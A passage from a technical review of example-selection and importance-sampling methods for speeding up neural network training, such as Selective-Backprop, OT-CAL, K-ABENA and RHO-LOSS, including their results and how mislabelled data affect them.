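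The published SVHN numbers also conflict. In the paper's opening figure, Selective-Backprop cuts training time on SVHN roughly in half, not to less than a third. The target error in that figure is 1.72%, which is 1.2 times the final error of ordinary training according to the caption, but the final error itself according to the table of speedups. A twofold speedup would be only slightly above the 1.7 expected from less computation per pass, so much less of the gain would need another explanation. The CIFAR-100 results have a smaller discrepancy, because the table lists a speedup of 1.2 for the strictest target although, according to the text, Selective-Backprop did not reach that target in the time allowed. The CIFAR-10 results are the most dependable of the three and show a modest gain.

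### What strong selection costs

Keeping fewer examples speeds up the early part of training but can leave the model with a higher final error. Selective-Backprop's final error was within 0.92% of ordinary training's on CIFAR-10 when it kept 20% of examples, and within 2.54% on CIFAR-100 when it kept 25%. These figures are probably percentage points, in which case the CIFAR-10 model made up to 30% more mistakes than one trained ordinarily.

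Jiang and colleagues also plotted training time against error for every configuration they had run and picked out those that no other configuration beat on both. Selective-Backprop and Stale-SB accounted for 72% of these on CIFAR-10, 80% on SVHN and 47% on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training accounted for 43%. These proportions are only a rough guide because they depend on how many versions of each method the researchers ran. With very long training budgets, ordinary training reached the lowest error, so someone who wants the best possible model and can wait for it has little reason to use Selective-Backprop. *CAPSkip* (Choi, 2026) also reports that Selective-Backprop ended 0.39 points below ordinary training of the same length when fine-tuning an image transformer on CIFAR-100.

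Wrong labels are a further problem. If a photograph of a dog carries the label "cat", a good model will keep predicting "dog", and the loss will stay high for as long as the model is right. Suppose a fraction q of the labels are wrong and all of those examples sit at the top of the loss ranking. Their share of the examples that Selective-Backprop trains on is then

1 − (1 − q)^(β + 1)

At β = 2, if 1% of the images in a dataset are wrongly labelled, they can make up at most 3% of the training batches. The maximum rises to 27% if 10% are wrongly labelled, and to 49% if 20% are. The actual shares would be lower because a partly trained model also has high losses on many correctly labelled images.

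Loss alone doesn't distinguish a mislabelled example from one that the model has yet to learn, though comparing it with a reference model's loss can help. Jiang and colleagues tested Selective-Backprop on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 1%, 10% and 20% of the training images. It was faster than ordinary training in all three cases, and its final accuracy was comparable at 1% and 10%. At 20%, it overfitted to the wrong labels and ended with a higher error. Balles and colleagues found that 10% was already enough to clearly harm loss-based selection, so the safe level of mislabelling probably varies with the dataset and the share of examples kept.

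### Adding recent improvement and class variety

Another response is to use the history of the loss as well as its current value. If an example's loss is high but falling, the model is learning from it. If the loss has been high for many epochs without moving, the label may be wrong or the image unreadable. Talukdar and Yoo (2026), in *OT-CAL*, build this into a method that gives each example five scores, all from the forward pass:

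- difficulty, the loss as a share of the largest loss in the batch;
- learnability, which here means how far the loss has fallen below a running average of the example's own earlier losses;
- the size of the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, as a cheap estimate of gradient size;
- uncertainty, or how widely the prediction is spread over the categories;
- variety, which is higher when few other examples in the batch belong to the same category.

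The program keeps a target, a set of preferred values for the five scores, and trains on the half of the batch whose scores are closest to it, rather than simply taking the highest scorers. The target starts at the average of the first batch. After each update, it moves 5% of the way towards a weighted average of the examples just selected, in which those nearest the target count most. The weights come from optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another, which also gives the method its name. The weighting doesn't affect which examples the program picks for a given target, and it added only 0.2 to 0.3 points of accuracy over equal weights.

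Talukdar and Yoo expect the target to shift during training from hard examples to improving ones, but they did not record the target in their runs, and nothing in the update rule moves it towards either kind. Staying close to a typical profile may instead help by excluding both the examples the model has fully learned and those it will never learn.

Removing each score in turn and retraining on CIFAR-100 showed how much each one mattered. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points without learnability, 0.8 without variety, 0.6 without uncertainty, 0.3 without the gradient estimate and only 0.2 without difficulty, the score closest to Selective-Backprop's. Difficulty and the gradient estimate both rise as the probability of the correct answer falls, so each can partly replace the other, and removing them one at a time understates their combined value.

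The best version of OT-CAL was more accurate than Selective-Backprop in all four settings when half of each batch was kept. This version feeds the five scores through a small network trained to predict gradient size. In the table, Tiny-ImageNet is a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 categories, and the COCO figures are mean average precision.

| Dataset and model | All examples | Selective-Backprop | OT-CAL | OT-CAL's speedup over all examples |
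|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 1.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.3 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 1.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, vision transformer | 68.5 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 1.18 |
| COCO, DETR detector | 42.0 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 1.18 |

The gain over Selective-Backprop is 1.1 to 1.9 points. The speedups are close to the 1.2 that the cost formula gives for keeping half of the examples, and well below the 1.5 possible if scoring and training shared one forward pass with no extra computation. For CIFAR-100, Talukdar and Yoo timed the simpler version, which omits the extra network and scored 75.4.

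In three of the four settings, OT-CAL also matched or slightly exceeded training on all examples. Talukdar and Yoo tentatively suggest that skipping examples the model has already learned reduces overfitting. Training on a random half of each batch might also reduce it somewhat, but they did not test this. They gave every method the same number of epochs, so they also did not test training on all examples for only as long as OT-CAL took. On CIFAR-100, where training on all examples was 1.7 points ahead, that would have meant about 200 epochs instead of 250, and the shorter run could well have kept most of the lead.

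## Sampling by gradient size and correcting the bias

Loss-based selection changes the objective by giving hard examples extra influence. Importance sampling also draws some examples more often, but it corrects for this with importance weights, so any benefit has to come from less noise in each update.

Suppose the dataset has N examples and the program draws example i with probability p_i. The weight that restores the original objective is 1/(N·p_i), because the expected weighted gradient is then

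p₁ · g₁/(N·p₁) + … + p_N · g_N/(N·p_N) = (g₁ + … + g_N)/N

The probabilities cancel as long as none of them is zero. Weighting therefore can't correct the bias of a rule that always takes the tenth of examples with the highest loss, because the other nine tenths have zero probability of being selected.

### Four gradients

For example, a model with one parameter might have a dataset of four examples whose gradients are 8, 2, 1 and 1. The true average gradient is 3. The table shows the results when the program draws each example in proportion to the size of its gradient and then applies the weight.

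| Gradient | Chance of a draw | Weight | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2/3 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 3 | 3 |

Sampling in proportion to size and applying the weights gives the true gradient on every draw, so the variance is 0. A single uniform draw is also right on average, but its variance is 8.5. Without the weights, sampling in proportion to size gives an average of 5.83, almost twice the true gradient.

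The variance reaches zero here only because all four gradients have the same sign. If the second one were −2, the true average would be 2, and the weighted draws would be 3, −3, 3 and 3. Their variance is 5, against 13.5 for uniform draws. Importance sampling removes the noise from differences in gradient size, but not the noise from differences in direction.

### Why gradient size is the best score

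With many parameters, each gradient is a vector, and its size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared components. Adding up the variances of all the components gives the variance of one weighted draw:

(1/N²) · (‖g₁‖²/p₁ + … + ‖g_N‖²/p_N) − ‖average gradient‖²

Only the part in brackets depends on the probabilities. Raising p_i slightly lowers the sum at a rate of ‖g_i‖²/p_i², and lowering p_j by the same amount raises it at a rate of ‖g_j‖²/p_j². At the minimum, no such change can lower the sum, so ‖g_i‖/p_i must be the same for every example. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to the gradient norms. *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (Alain, Lamb and colleagues, 2015) gives a full proof.

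Ordinary training doesn't compute the gradient norm of each example. The backward pass sums the gradients over a whole batch, which is much of why it is efficient. Storing a separate gradient for each example would take as much memory per example as the model's parameters, and running the examples one at a time would waste most of the hardware's capacity. Alain and colleagues used a shortcut that computes the norms without storing the gradients, but it doesn't work for convolutional layers, which reuse the same parameters at many positions in an image.

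They therefore tested the idea on photographs of house numbers, using a plain network that ignored the layout of the pixels. One processor trained the network while three others kept recomputing the norms. The training loss fell faster than with uniform sampling and reached zero, but the final test error was 7.56%, against 7.54% for uniform sampling. Alain and colleagues suggest that the noise of uniform sampling had acted as a kind of regularization, which limits overfitting.

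### The last-layer bound

Katharopoulos and Fleuret's *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* replaces the exact norm with an upper bound that takes one forward pass. The gradient for any layer's weights depends on three things: the input to that layer, the error signal at the network's output, and the way the layers in between carry that signal back. The norm can't exceed the product of the three sizes. If C is the largest value that the first and third reach together, over all layers and examples, then

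gradient norm ≤ (number of layers) · C · (size of the output signal)

C and the number of layers are the same for every example, so they cancel when the program turns scores into sampling probabilities, leaving only the output signal. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, this signal is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct category's entry.

The inequality is sound, but the score is useful only if the other two factors vary little between examples. Katharopoulos and Fleuret expected little variation because modern networks normalize the values inside their layers. To check, they trained a network on CIFAR-100 and computed the true gradient norms of 1,024 images every 3,000 updates. They then compared the resulting probabilities with those from the bound and from the loss. Over 16,384 points, the squared errors added up to 0.002 for the bound and 0.017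 for the loss. Kutsuna (2025), in *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training*, also found a clear proportional relationship between the output signal and the full gradient norm in a small network trained on pictures of clothing.

The loss tracks the norm well only when both are small, because the loss has no upper limit while the output signal cannot exceed the square root of 2. Suppose the model gives the correct category a probability of 10% for one image and 0.1% for another, and puts the rest on a single wrong category. The losses are 2.3 and 6.9, so sampling by loss would draw the second image three times as often, but the output signals differ by only 11% (1.27 and 1.41).

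Sampling by loss can therefore make updates noisier. Katharopoulos and Fleuret drew batches of 128 from the 1,024 images and measured how far each batch's gradient was from the gradient of the whole set. Sampling by the bound gave gradients almost as close as sampling by the true norm. Sampling by loss gave gradients that were further off than those from uniform sampling, especially early in training, even with the correct weights.

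### The algorithm and its switch

The program scores a candidate batch of B examples and draws a training batch of b from it. The switch depends on τ, the equivalent increase in the size of a uniform batch. Each update goes as follows:

1. If τ is below a chosen threshold, the program draws b examples uniformly, trains on them as usual and scores them from the same forward pass.
2. If τ is above the threshold, it draws B examples uniformly, scores them, and turns the scores into probabilities p_i. It then draws b examples with those probabilities, allowing repeats, and trains on them with weights 1/(B·p_i).
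3. Either way, it uses the new scores to update a running average of τ.

Katharopoulos and Fleuret recommend a candidate batch two to six times the size of the training batch. Their formula for τ simplifies to

τ = √(B · (p₁² + … + p_B²))

This is 1 when all the scores are equal, as they nearly are at the start of training, and grows as the scores spread out. The rule compares it with the break-even factor, (ρ + 3)/3.

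The square root in this formula is a mistake that comes from assuming a batch τ times larger has 1/τ² of the variance. For independent draws, the variance falls only to 1/τ, and the standard deviation to 1/√τ. Kutsuna used the correct relationship to define an "effective minibatch size", and tested it by running uniform sampling with the batch size adjusted at every step to match it. The loss and error curves were nearly the same as with importance sampling.

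The mistake makes the rule too cautious. Cutting the variance to a quarter is equivalent to using a batch four times as large, but the formula counts it as only twice as large. At ρ = 5, the program waits until the variance has fallen to 14% of its uniform level, when 37.5% would be enough. This may explain why Katharopoulos and Fleuret got good results with thresholds below the one they derived. In one experiment they used a threshold of 1.8 when the formula required 2.33, but squaring τ, as the correct rule does, gives 3.24, which is well above the requirement.

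Katharopoulos and Fleuret mention a limit that their τ leaves out, and this omission has the opposite effect. The candidate batch is itself a random draw, so even perfect sampling within it can't give a steadier gradient than training on all B candidates. With the candidate batch's own noise included, the variance within the batch has to fall to 17.5% at ρ = 5, so the published rule is still slightly stricter than necessary there. At ρ = 3 it has to fall to 16.7%, but the published rule allows 25%, which is too lenient.

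The guarantee is only that sampling by gradient size takes less computation than a larger uniform batch with equally little noise. Ordinary training doesn't use that larger batch, and when noise isn't the main limit on training, reducing it may not save enough updates to offset the computation spent on scoring examples.

### Results at equal time

Katharopoulos and Fleuret gave each method the same wall-clock time and lowered the learning rate at set elapsed times, so no method gained an advantage by reaching a rate drop sooner. They averaged the results over three runs.

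| Task | Test error, uniform | Test error, last-layer bound | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34% | 32% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning on indoor scenes | 33.74% | 28.06% | 17% |
| Digits read one pixel at a time | 11.39% | 10.55% | 7% |

The reductions are as published and differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded CIFAR errors. The training loss improved much more, by a factor of more than ten on CIFAR-10 and about three on CIFAR-100. Sampling by loss sped up training somewhat on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, and it slowed training on the digits.

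The 17% measures speed more than final accuracy. It comes from half an hour of fine-tuning a network that was pretrained on a large image collection and soon classified many of the new images correctly. After that half hour, importance sampling was close to the best error that Katharopoulos and Fleuret expected on this dataset, and uniform sampling might have reached a similar error with more time.

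Other researchers have reported weaker results, though not always for the same method. Jiang and colleagues compared Selective-Backprop with what they described as the 2018 method, for which they measured speedups over ordinary training of 1.1 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10, 0.8 to 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 to 3.4 on house numbers. Their version kept the switch and the candidate batch, but it scored examples by loss instead of the last-layer bound and left out the importance weights. The theory depends on both the bound and the weights. The comparison is therefore between two loss-based methods and is weak evidence about the bound.

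Kutsuna's test is closer to the original. It used gradient scores to choose each training batch of 128 from 1,024 candidates. On chest X-rays, each update took about three times as long as a uniform one, which suggests that scoring was on for most or all of the run. The model's mean average precision was 23.4 after 35,000 updates, which took about 13 hours. Uniform sampling reached 24.7 after 70,000 updates, which took under 9 hours. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, the method was unstable. In one setting its average error was 16.8%, against 12.7% for uniform sampling. The test used eight candidates per training example, which is above the recommended range, so these results probably understate what the method can do.

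Kutsuna's own method, EMAIS, avoids scoring passes. It keeps a running average of each example's output signal, updated whenever the example appears in a training batch, and raises the learning rate because the gradients are steadier. After 70,000 updates on the X-rays, precision was 25.7, a point above uniform sampling. On CINIC-10, EMAIS had a lower error than ordinary shuffling in seven of eight settings, by less than 0.4 points each time. These gains are small, but an update took almost exactly as long as one with uniform sampling. Like other methods that rely on stored scores, EMAIS needs several passes through the data.

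### Whether deep networks need the weights

Biased selection often does less harm in practice than the algebra suggests. Loshchilov and Hutter got lower accuracy on held-out data when they added importance weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting some examples more heavily changed a deep network's predictions early in training, but that the effect faded over later epochs as long as the network could classify all of its training data correctly. This might explain why the weights matter less than expected. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a similar early influence on CIFAR-10.

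If a network can fit every example, training involves less of a trade-off between them, so weighting some more heavily has less effect. This doesn't hold for a small model that can't fit all its data, or for a large one that is trained on each example only once. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularization and batch normalization restored some of the example weights' influence.

Weights don't solve the problem of wrong labels either. Mindermann and colleagues found that selection by gradient norm, like selection by loss, overwhelmingly picked examples whose labels they had deliberately corrupted. Correct weights keep the total influence of these examples the same as under uniform sampling, but the examples still take up much of the training batch.

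### K-ABENA

*K-ABENA* (Bonbhel, 2026) applies the weights to methods that skip backward passes. By default, the program sorts the examples by loss, trains on all of the hardest 60%, and samples three in ten of the easiest 40%. An easy example's chance of selection depends partly on its loss, but also includes a fixed amount that keeps it from falling near zero. The program weights each sampled easy example by 1 divided by its chance of selection, about 3.3 on average, to make up for the ones left out.

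This skips 28% of the backward passes. In a deep network, total computation would fall by about 19% if training could reuse the activations from scoring. If it couldn't, scoring would make the run take 5% more computation than an ordinary one. Bonbhel's software can also choose examples by their losses from the previous epoch, which avoids the forward pass for the ones it skips.

K-ABENA is meant to match the results of ordinary training, not improve on them. Across six tasks on small public datasets, it skipped 28% to 54% of backward passes and roughly matched the results of training on all the data. For example, a handwritten-digit classifier scored 96.09% with both methods.

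The largest differences appeared on a synthetic fraud-detection task in which 0.17% of 20,000 cases were fraudulent. Bonbhel measured the chance that a model ranks a random fraud above a random legitimate case, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Training on all examples scored 0.9998 and K-ABENA scored 0.9991. Two earlier versions without weights scored 0.53 and 0.56, and training on only the highest-loss examples scored 0.45. Late in training, the true gradient had shrunk to about 0.0007 while the error from unweighted selection stayed at about 0.15, so the error mostly determined the updates. When 5% of cases were fraudulent, every version scored at least 0.9965.

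Online hard example mining has nevertheless succeeded in object detection, where the imbalance can be even greater. The difference may be due to the models. Bonbhel tested simple classifiers, in which changing the weights has a lasting effect, and one small network. The fraud result shows that unweighted selection can fail badly, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in deep networks, which Bonbhel did not test.

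Correcting the bias also makes the gradient noisier. K-ABENA's weights cut the error in the average gradient from 0.151 to 0.004, but raised the variance about tenfold compared with the unweighted version. The extra noise may interact badly with Adam and similar optimizers, which are used to train most large models. With one of these, AMSGrad, K-ABENA's score on the fraud task fell from 0.9991 to 0.806.

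### Examples that differ in cost

All of these methods assume that every example takes the same amount of computation. In text, a long example can take ten times as much as a short one. Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, multiply the expected number of updates by the average cost of an update and minimize the product. The best probabilities are then proportional to

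gradient norm / √cost

If two examples have equal gradient norms but one takes four times as much computation, the program should draw that one half as often. In a synthetic test, sampling by gradient norm alone needed the fewest updates, but the rule that also accounts for each example's computation used the least computation in total.

Mohri and colleagues then applied the rule to reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on its own answers to problems. They replaced the gradient norm with the size of the advantage, which measures how far an answer's reward is from the average reward for the same problem. The two were almost perfectly correlated, and training computes the advantage anyway, so scoring adds almost no computation. On competition mathematics, a model with 8 billion parameters matched the best accuracy of ordinary training while processing 51% fewer tokens in its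 gradient updates. This figure excludes the computation needed to generate the answers.

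## Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

Rules based on loss or gradient size select the examples with the largest errors, whether or not training can reduce those errors. Some examples stay hard because their labels are wrong or ambiguous, as with a scrawled digit that could be a 2 or a 5. Others are outliers, correctly labelled examples that look unlike almost anything in the test data, such as an X-ray in a collection of holiday photographs. Mindermann and colleagues argue that neither kind deserves priority. They instead select examples by reducible loss, which is the current model's loss minus the loss of a reference model trained on separate data.

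The argument for skipping examples is stronger for mislabelled ones than for outliers, because a model learns something false from a wrong label. An outlier is correctly labelled but seldom matters, so whether to skip it depends on whether the user cares about rare cases or only about average accuracy.

### How often the usual rules pick wrong labels

Mindermann and colleagues switched the labels of a random 10% of training images and had each selection rule keep one candidate in ten. Selection by loss and by gradient norm mostly picked images with switched labels. The table shows final test accuracy in percent, without and with the wrong labels.

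| Dataset | Uniform sampling | Highest loss | Largest gradient | Gradient with importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 → 85 | 90 → 28 | 61 → 23 | 89 → 84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 → 50 | 42 → 4 | 42 → 4 | 55 → 48 |
| CINIC-10 | 80 → 78 | 36 → 16 | 50 → 16 | 82 → 79 |

Training on the highest-loss examples did badly on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 even without wrong labels, and with them its accuracy collapses. Selective-Backprop, the method of Jiang and colleagues, tolerated the same share of wrong labels on CIFAR-10, probably because mislabelled examples could make up only about a quarter of its batches. They could fill every batch under a rule that keeps only the tenth of examples with the highest losses.

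Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, measured how often importance sampling by gradient norm draws mislabelled images. In their harshest test, they mislabelled the quarter of CIFAR-10 images with the largest gradients. These images made up 83% of the draws, and the network did no better than guessing. When they mislabelled a random tenth instead, the sampler drew mislabelled images 5.9 times as often as uniform sampling would, yet the network reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.8% under uniform sampling. The importance weights reduce the effect of each of these draws, which may be why the oversampling did no harm in the milder test.

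Ambiguous labels seem to harm hard-example selection less than wrong ones do. When a random 10% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, training on the quarter of images with the largest prediction errors gave 27.5% accuracy, against 81.8% for a random quarter. On Food-101, a set of food photographs with ambiguous labels, Horváth and colleagues found that training on the half with the largest errors gave accuracy only 8.4 points lower than training on a random half.

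The problem also grows during training, because a high loss becomes more likely to mean a wrong label as the model improves. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early on, as long as they are in the majority. Once the model has fitted them, their gradients shrink and those of the mislabelled examples dominate.

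To study outliers, Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 that kept every image from 20 of the 100 classes and only 6% of the images from the rest, so an image from a common class was 17 times as likely to appear in the test as one from a rare class. Selection by loss and by gradient norm picked images from the rare classes more often than uniform sampling did. This is an imperfect test of outliers because an image from a rare class can still be typical of that class.

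### Why avoiding high losses isn't enough

A program that avoided the examples with the highest losses would train mostly on easy ones. Horváth and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a quarter of CIFAR-10 when a quarter of the labels were wrong, with the same number of updates each time. One rule kept the images whose given labels small networks predicted most confidently. At most 0.1% of its selection was mislabelled, and accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 74.7% for a random quarter. Another rule ranked the images by loss under three small networks and kept those with an average rank near the middle. More of its selection was mislabelled, about 3.6%, but accuracy was higher, at 85.9%.

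The model's uncertainty doesn't reliably separate hard examples from mislabelled ones either. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two images of a nevus, an ordinary mole. One is correctly labelled but hard to learn, and the other is mislabelled "melanoma". The spread of the model's predictions was not a reliable way to distinguish them. Agreement with the given label during training was more informative, because the model's predictions sometimes match the correct label of a hard image but rarely match a wrong label.

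### Deriving reducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues look for the example that would most reduce the loss on held-out data (examples set aside from training) if the model trained on it next. Training a copy of the model on each candidate and testing every copy would take far too much computation, so they use Bayes' rule to find the example with less computation.

Let D be the data the model has already trained on, H the held-out data, and (x, y) a candidate image with its label. The best candidate is the one that makes the labels in H most probable. By Bayes' rule,

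p(labels in H | D, x, y) = p(y | x, D, H) · p(labels in H | D) / p(y | x, D)

The second factor is the same for every candidate, assuming that an image without its label teaches the model nothing, so the program can ignore it. Since loss is minus the logarithm of probability, taking logarithms leaves

score = loss on (x, y) after training on D − loss on (x, y) after training on D and H

The rule works because learning from the held-out data changes the probability of a candidate's label by the same factor as learning from the candidate changes the probability of the held-out labels, taken together. If the held-out data would raise the probability of the candidate's label from 20% to 80%, learning from the candidate would make the held-out labels four times as probable. The held-out data don't make a random wrong label more probable, and they help little with an outlier because they contain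 few examples like it. An example that the model has already learned has almost no loss left to reduce.

Three approximations make the score practical:

1. Ordinary gradient training replaces exact Bayesian inference, which is infeasible for neural networks.
2. The reference model trains only on H, so its losses never change and the program can compute them once.
3. The reference model can be smaller and less accurate than the model being trained.

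Mindermann and colleagues tested each simplification on a set of handwritten digits with duplicated images and 10% wrong labels. They compared how each simplified version ranked the candidates with the ranking from ensembles of five networks, trained to convergence after every selection. The rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.75 for a single network, 0.76 for a single gradient step per batch, 0.63 with a fixed reference model and 0.51 with a small one. They describe the selections as similar throughout, but 0.51 is only a moderate correlation. The derivation is a good reason to try the score, but only training runs can show that the final version works.

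The second approximation, keeping the reference model fixed, helped in the long run. On CIFAR-10, the main model reached 75% accuracy in 30 epochs with a fixed reference and went on to reach 90%. With a reference model that kept learning from the selected data, it reached 75% in 24 epochs but then stalled at 88%. The selected data suited the main model, and training on them made the reference model worse. BLADE, which *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) lists among the method's successors, instead keeps its reference model synchronized with training.

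Deng, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection*, criticize the approximations as unprincipled and derive one that also accounts for the current model's uncertainty. With the same reference model, their version reached 52.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 52 epochs instead of 77, and its final accuracy was 63% instead of 61%. The original approximations therefore seem to slow training somewhat.

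### The algorithm

The resulting method is called RHO-LOSS, short for reducible holdout loss selection.

1. Train a small reference model on held-out data and keep the version with the lowest loss on the main training set.
2. Run it once over the training set and store its loss on every example.
3. For each update, draw a random candidate batch, usually of 320 examples, and compute the current model's losses.
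4. Subtract the stored losses, and train on the 32 examples with the largest differences.

The program uses no importance weights. It scores each example separately, on the assumption that training on one of the 32 hardly affects the value of the others.

Here is how the score treats three candidates with invented losses:

| Candidate | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
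| Already learnt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mislabelled | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Learnable | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Selection by loss picks the mislabelled example, while selection by reducible loss picks the learnable one. If the model later memorized the wrong label and its loss on that example fell to 0.5, the example's reducible loss would be −3.3, and the program would be very unlikely to select it again. Choosing the lowest reference loss alone would also avoid wrong labels, but it would favour the example the model has already learnt. When Mindermann and colleagues tested that rule on Clothing-1M, it reached only 48% accuracy, compared with 70% for uniform sampling.

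The held-out data don't have to be clean. For Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web, the reference model was trained on a tenth of them. Random mistakes in that tenth don't help a model predict random mistakes elsewhere. Consistent mistakes could be more of a problem. If a shop always filed hoodies under "jacket", a reference model trained on the shop's labels would learn to do the same, and the wrong labels would look learnable. RHO-LOSS remained effective in a milder test of this kind, where half of the digits in some easily confused classes had the wrong label.

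### Results by dataset

Mindermann and colleagues counted how many epochs each method needed to reach a target accuracy. They use epochs and steps interchangeably, which implies that every method makes the same number of updates per epoch. The table gives the highest target that uniform sampling reached. SST-2 and CoLA are language tasks that involve judging sentiment and grammar, respectively.

| Dataset | Target | Epochs, uniform | Epochs, RHO-LOSS | Step saving | Final accuracy, uniform and RHO-LOSS |
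|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 69% | 30 | 2 | 15 times | 70%, 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 79 | 39 | 2.0 times | 87%, 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 75% | 62 | 27 | 2.3 times | 85%, 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 133 | 77 | 1.7 times | 54%, 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 47.5% | 116 | 65 | 1.8 times | 50%, 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 77.5% | 97 | 38 | 2.6 times | 80%, 83% |
| CINIC-10, 10% wrong labels | 67.5% | 38 | 17 | 2.2 times | 78%, 82% |
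| SST-2 | 90% | 6 | 3 | 2.0 times | 90%, 92% |
| CoLA | 75% | 34 | 3 | 11 times | 76%, 80% |

The Clothing-1M row covers only ResNet-50, whereas the published 18-fold reduction in steps is an average over several networks. At ρ = 10, each step takes about 4.3 times as much computation as a step with uniform sampling, so 18 times fewer steps cut computation roughly fourfold before counting the reference model. For ResNet-50 alone, the same calculation gives about 3.5. The published 2.7-fold reduction in computation includes the reference model, whose short training run and single pass over the million photographs would roughly account for the difference. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which retested RHO-LOSS on the language model BERT, leaves the reference model's computation out of its comparisons because many training runs can share it.

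Clothing-1M and CoLA are the only datasets in the table where the step saving exceeds a factor of 4.3. On CIFAR-100, RHO-LOSS needed fewer updates but about 2.5 times as much computation. The comparison can be more favourable in elapsed time. Deng and colleagues timed an epoch on CIFAR-100 at 14 seconds with uniform sampling and 18 seconds with RHO-LOSS, a much smaller gap than the difference in computation would suggest, perhaps because loading the images took most of the time. At those speeds, RHO-LOSS would reach the 52.5% target about 1.3 times faster than uniform sampling, but a 40% target only about 5% sooner.

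The large saving on Clothing-1M also depends on the target accuracy. Uniform sampling reached 60% in 2 epochs. RHO-LOSS needed only 1, but that epoch would take about twice as much computation as the 2 epochs of uniform sampling. The gap grew large near 69%, where uniform sampling was improving so slowly on its way to 70% that a small difference in accuracy meant a large difference in time. Mindermann and colleagues also used default training settings to show that RHO-LOSS needs no tuning, so they left the uniform baseline untuned as well. The 2-point gain in final accuracy is easier to interpret than the 18-fold speedup because it doesn't depend on a choice of target.

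### How much depends on noisy data

Mindermann and colleagues report that the speedup grows when labels are noisier, but their table supports this only weakly. The saving in training steps rose slightly on both CIFAR datasets but fell on CINIC-10 at the higher accuracy target. The accuracy targets were also lower for the noisy data, which weakens the comparison. The advantage in final accuracy grew more consistently, from 4 to 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 7 to 10 on CIFAR-100 and 3 to 4 on CINIC-10.

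Part of RHO-LOSS's accuracy advantage on clean data may come from extra data. In the CIFAR and language tests, every method trained on half of the dataset, and the other half was used to train the reference model. RHO-LOSS therefore benefited from examples that weren't available to uniform sampling. In a further experiment, Mindermann and colleagues used the whole dataset for training and split it between two reference models, each of which scored the half it hadn't trained on. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 68.1% with RHO-LOSS and 67.8% with uniform sampling, so the 7-point gap almost disappeared. On CIFAR-10 the gap shrank from 4 points to 1.4. RHO-LOSS still reached the higher accuracy targets sooner, by a factor of 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. The Clothing-1M result doesn't have this problem, because uniform sampling had access to all the training data there.

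RHO-LOSS also beat uniform sampling when Deng and colleagues trained on 100 categories of WebVision, a collection of noisy web images, reaching 42% accuracy compared with 27%. Their own method reached 60%, but it replaces the small reference model with CLIP, a large model already trained on captioned images, so some of its advantage may come from CLIP's much larger training set.

RHO-LOSS didn't speed up training for VGG11, an older network, on CIFAR-10, or for a few combinations of settings with which uniform sampling also did very badly. *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) reports that RHO-LOSS reached reasonable accuracy within a few epochs, then barely improved and finished behind other leading selection methods. That test may understate the method's performance, because it trained the reference model for 100 epochs, whereas Mindermann and colleagues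 keep the version with the lowest loss, which usually comes early. Horváth and colleagues used the same score in a sampler with importance weights, which did worse than uniform sampling even on clean data. Its results varied enormously between runs, apparently because it kept choosing from a small set of high-scoring images. The score seems to need the original procedure, which ranks a new random batch of candidates each time.

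Rare classes are a further risk, because a reference model that has seen few examples of a class will have a high loss on it, much as it would on wrong labels. Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues (2023) found in *REDUCR* that RHO-LOSS had better average accuracy than loss-based selection but was less consistent on the worst-performing class. Their method trains a separate reference model for each class and gives more weight to classes on which the main model is doing badly. On Clothing-1M, it raised worst-class accuracy by around 15% over the best earlier selection method. RHO-LOSS can still beat uniform sampling when some classes are rare, though. When Deng and colleagues made some CIFAR-10 classes up to 100 times rarer than others in the training set but not in the test set, RHO-LOSS reached a final accuracy of 62%, compared with 56% for uniform sampling.

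## Tests against uniform sampling at equal compute

Many reported speedups are based on how long two methods take to reach a target accuracy. This comparison can favour selection even when the choice of examples has no effect, because a model usually reaches its best accuracy only once its learning rate has decayed. If the selection method completes its learning-rate schedule early, it is compared with a baseline that is still partway through its own.

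### A speedup from nothing

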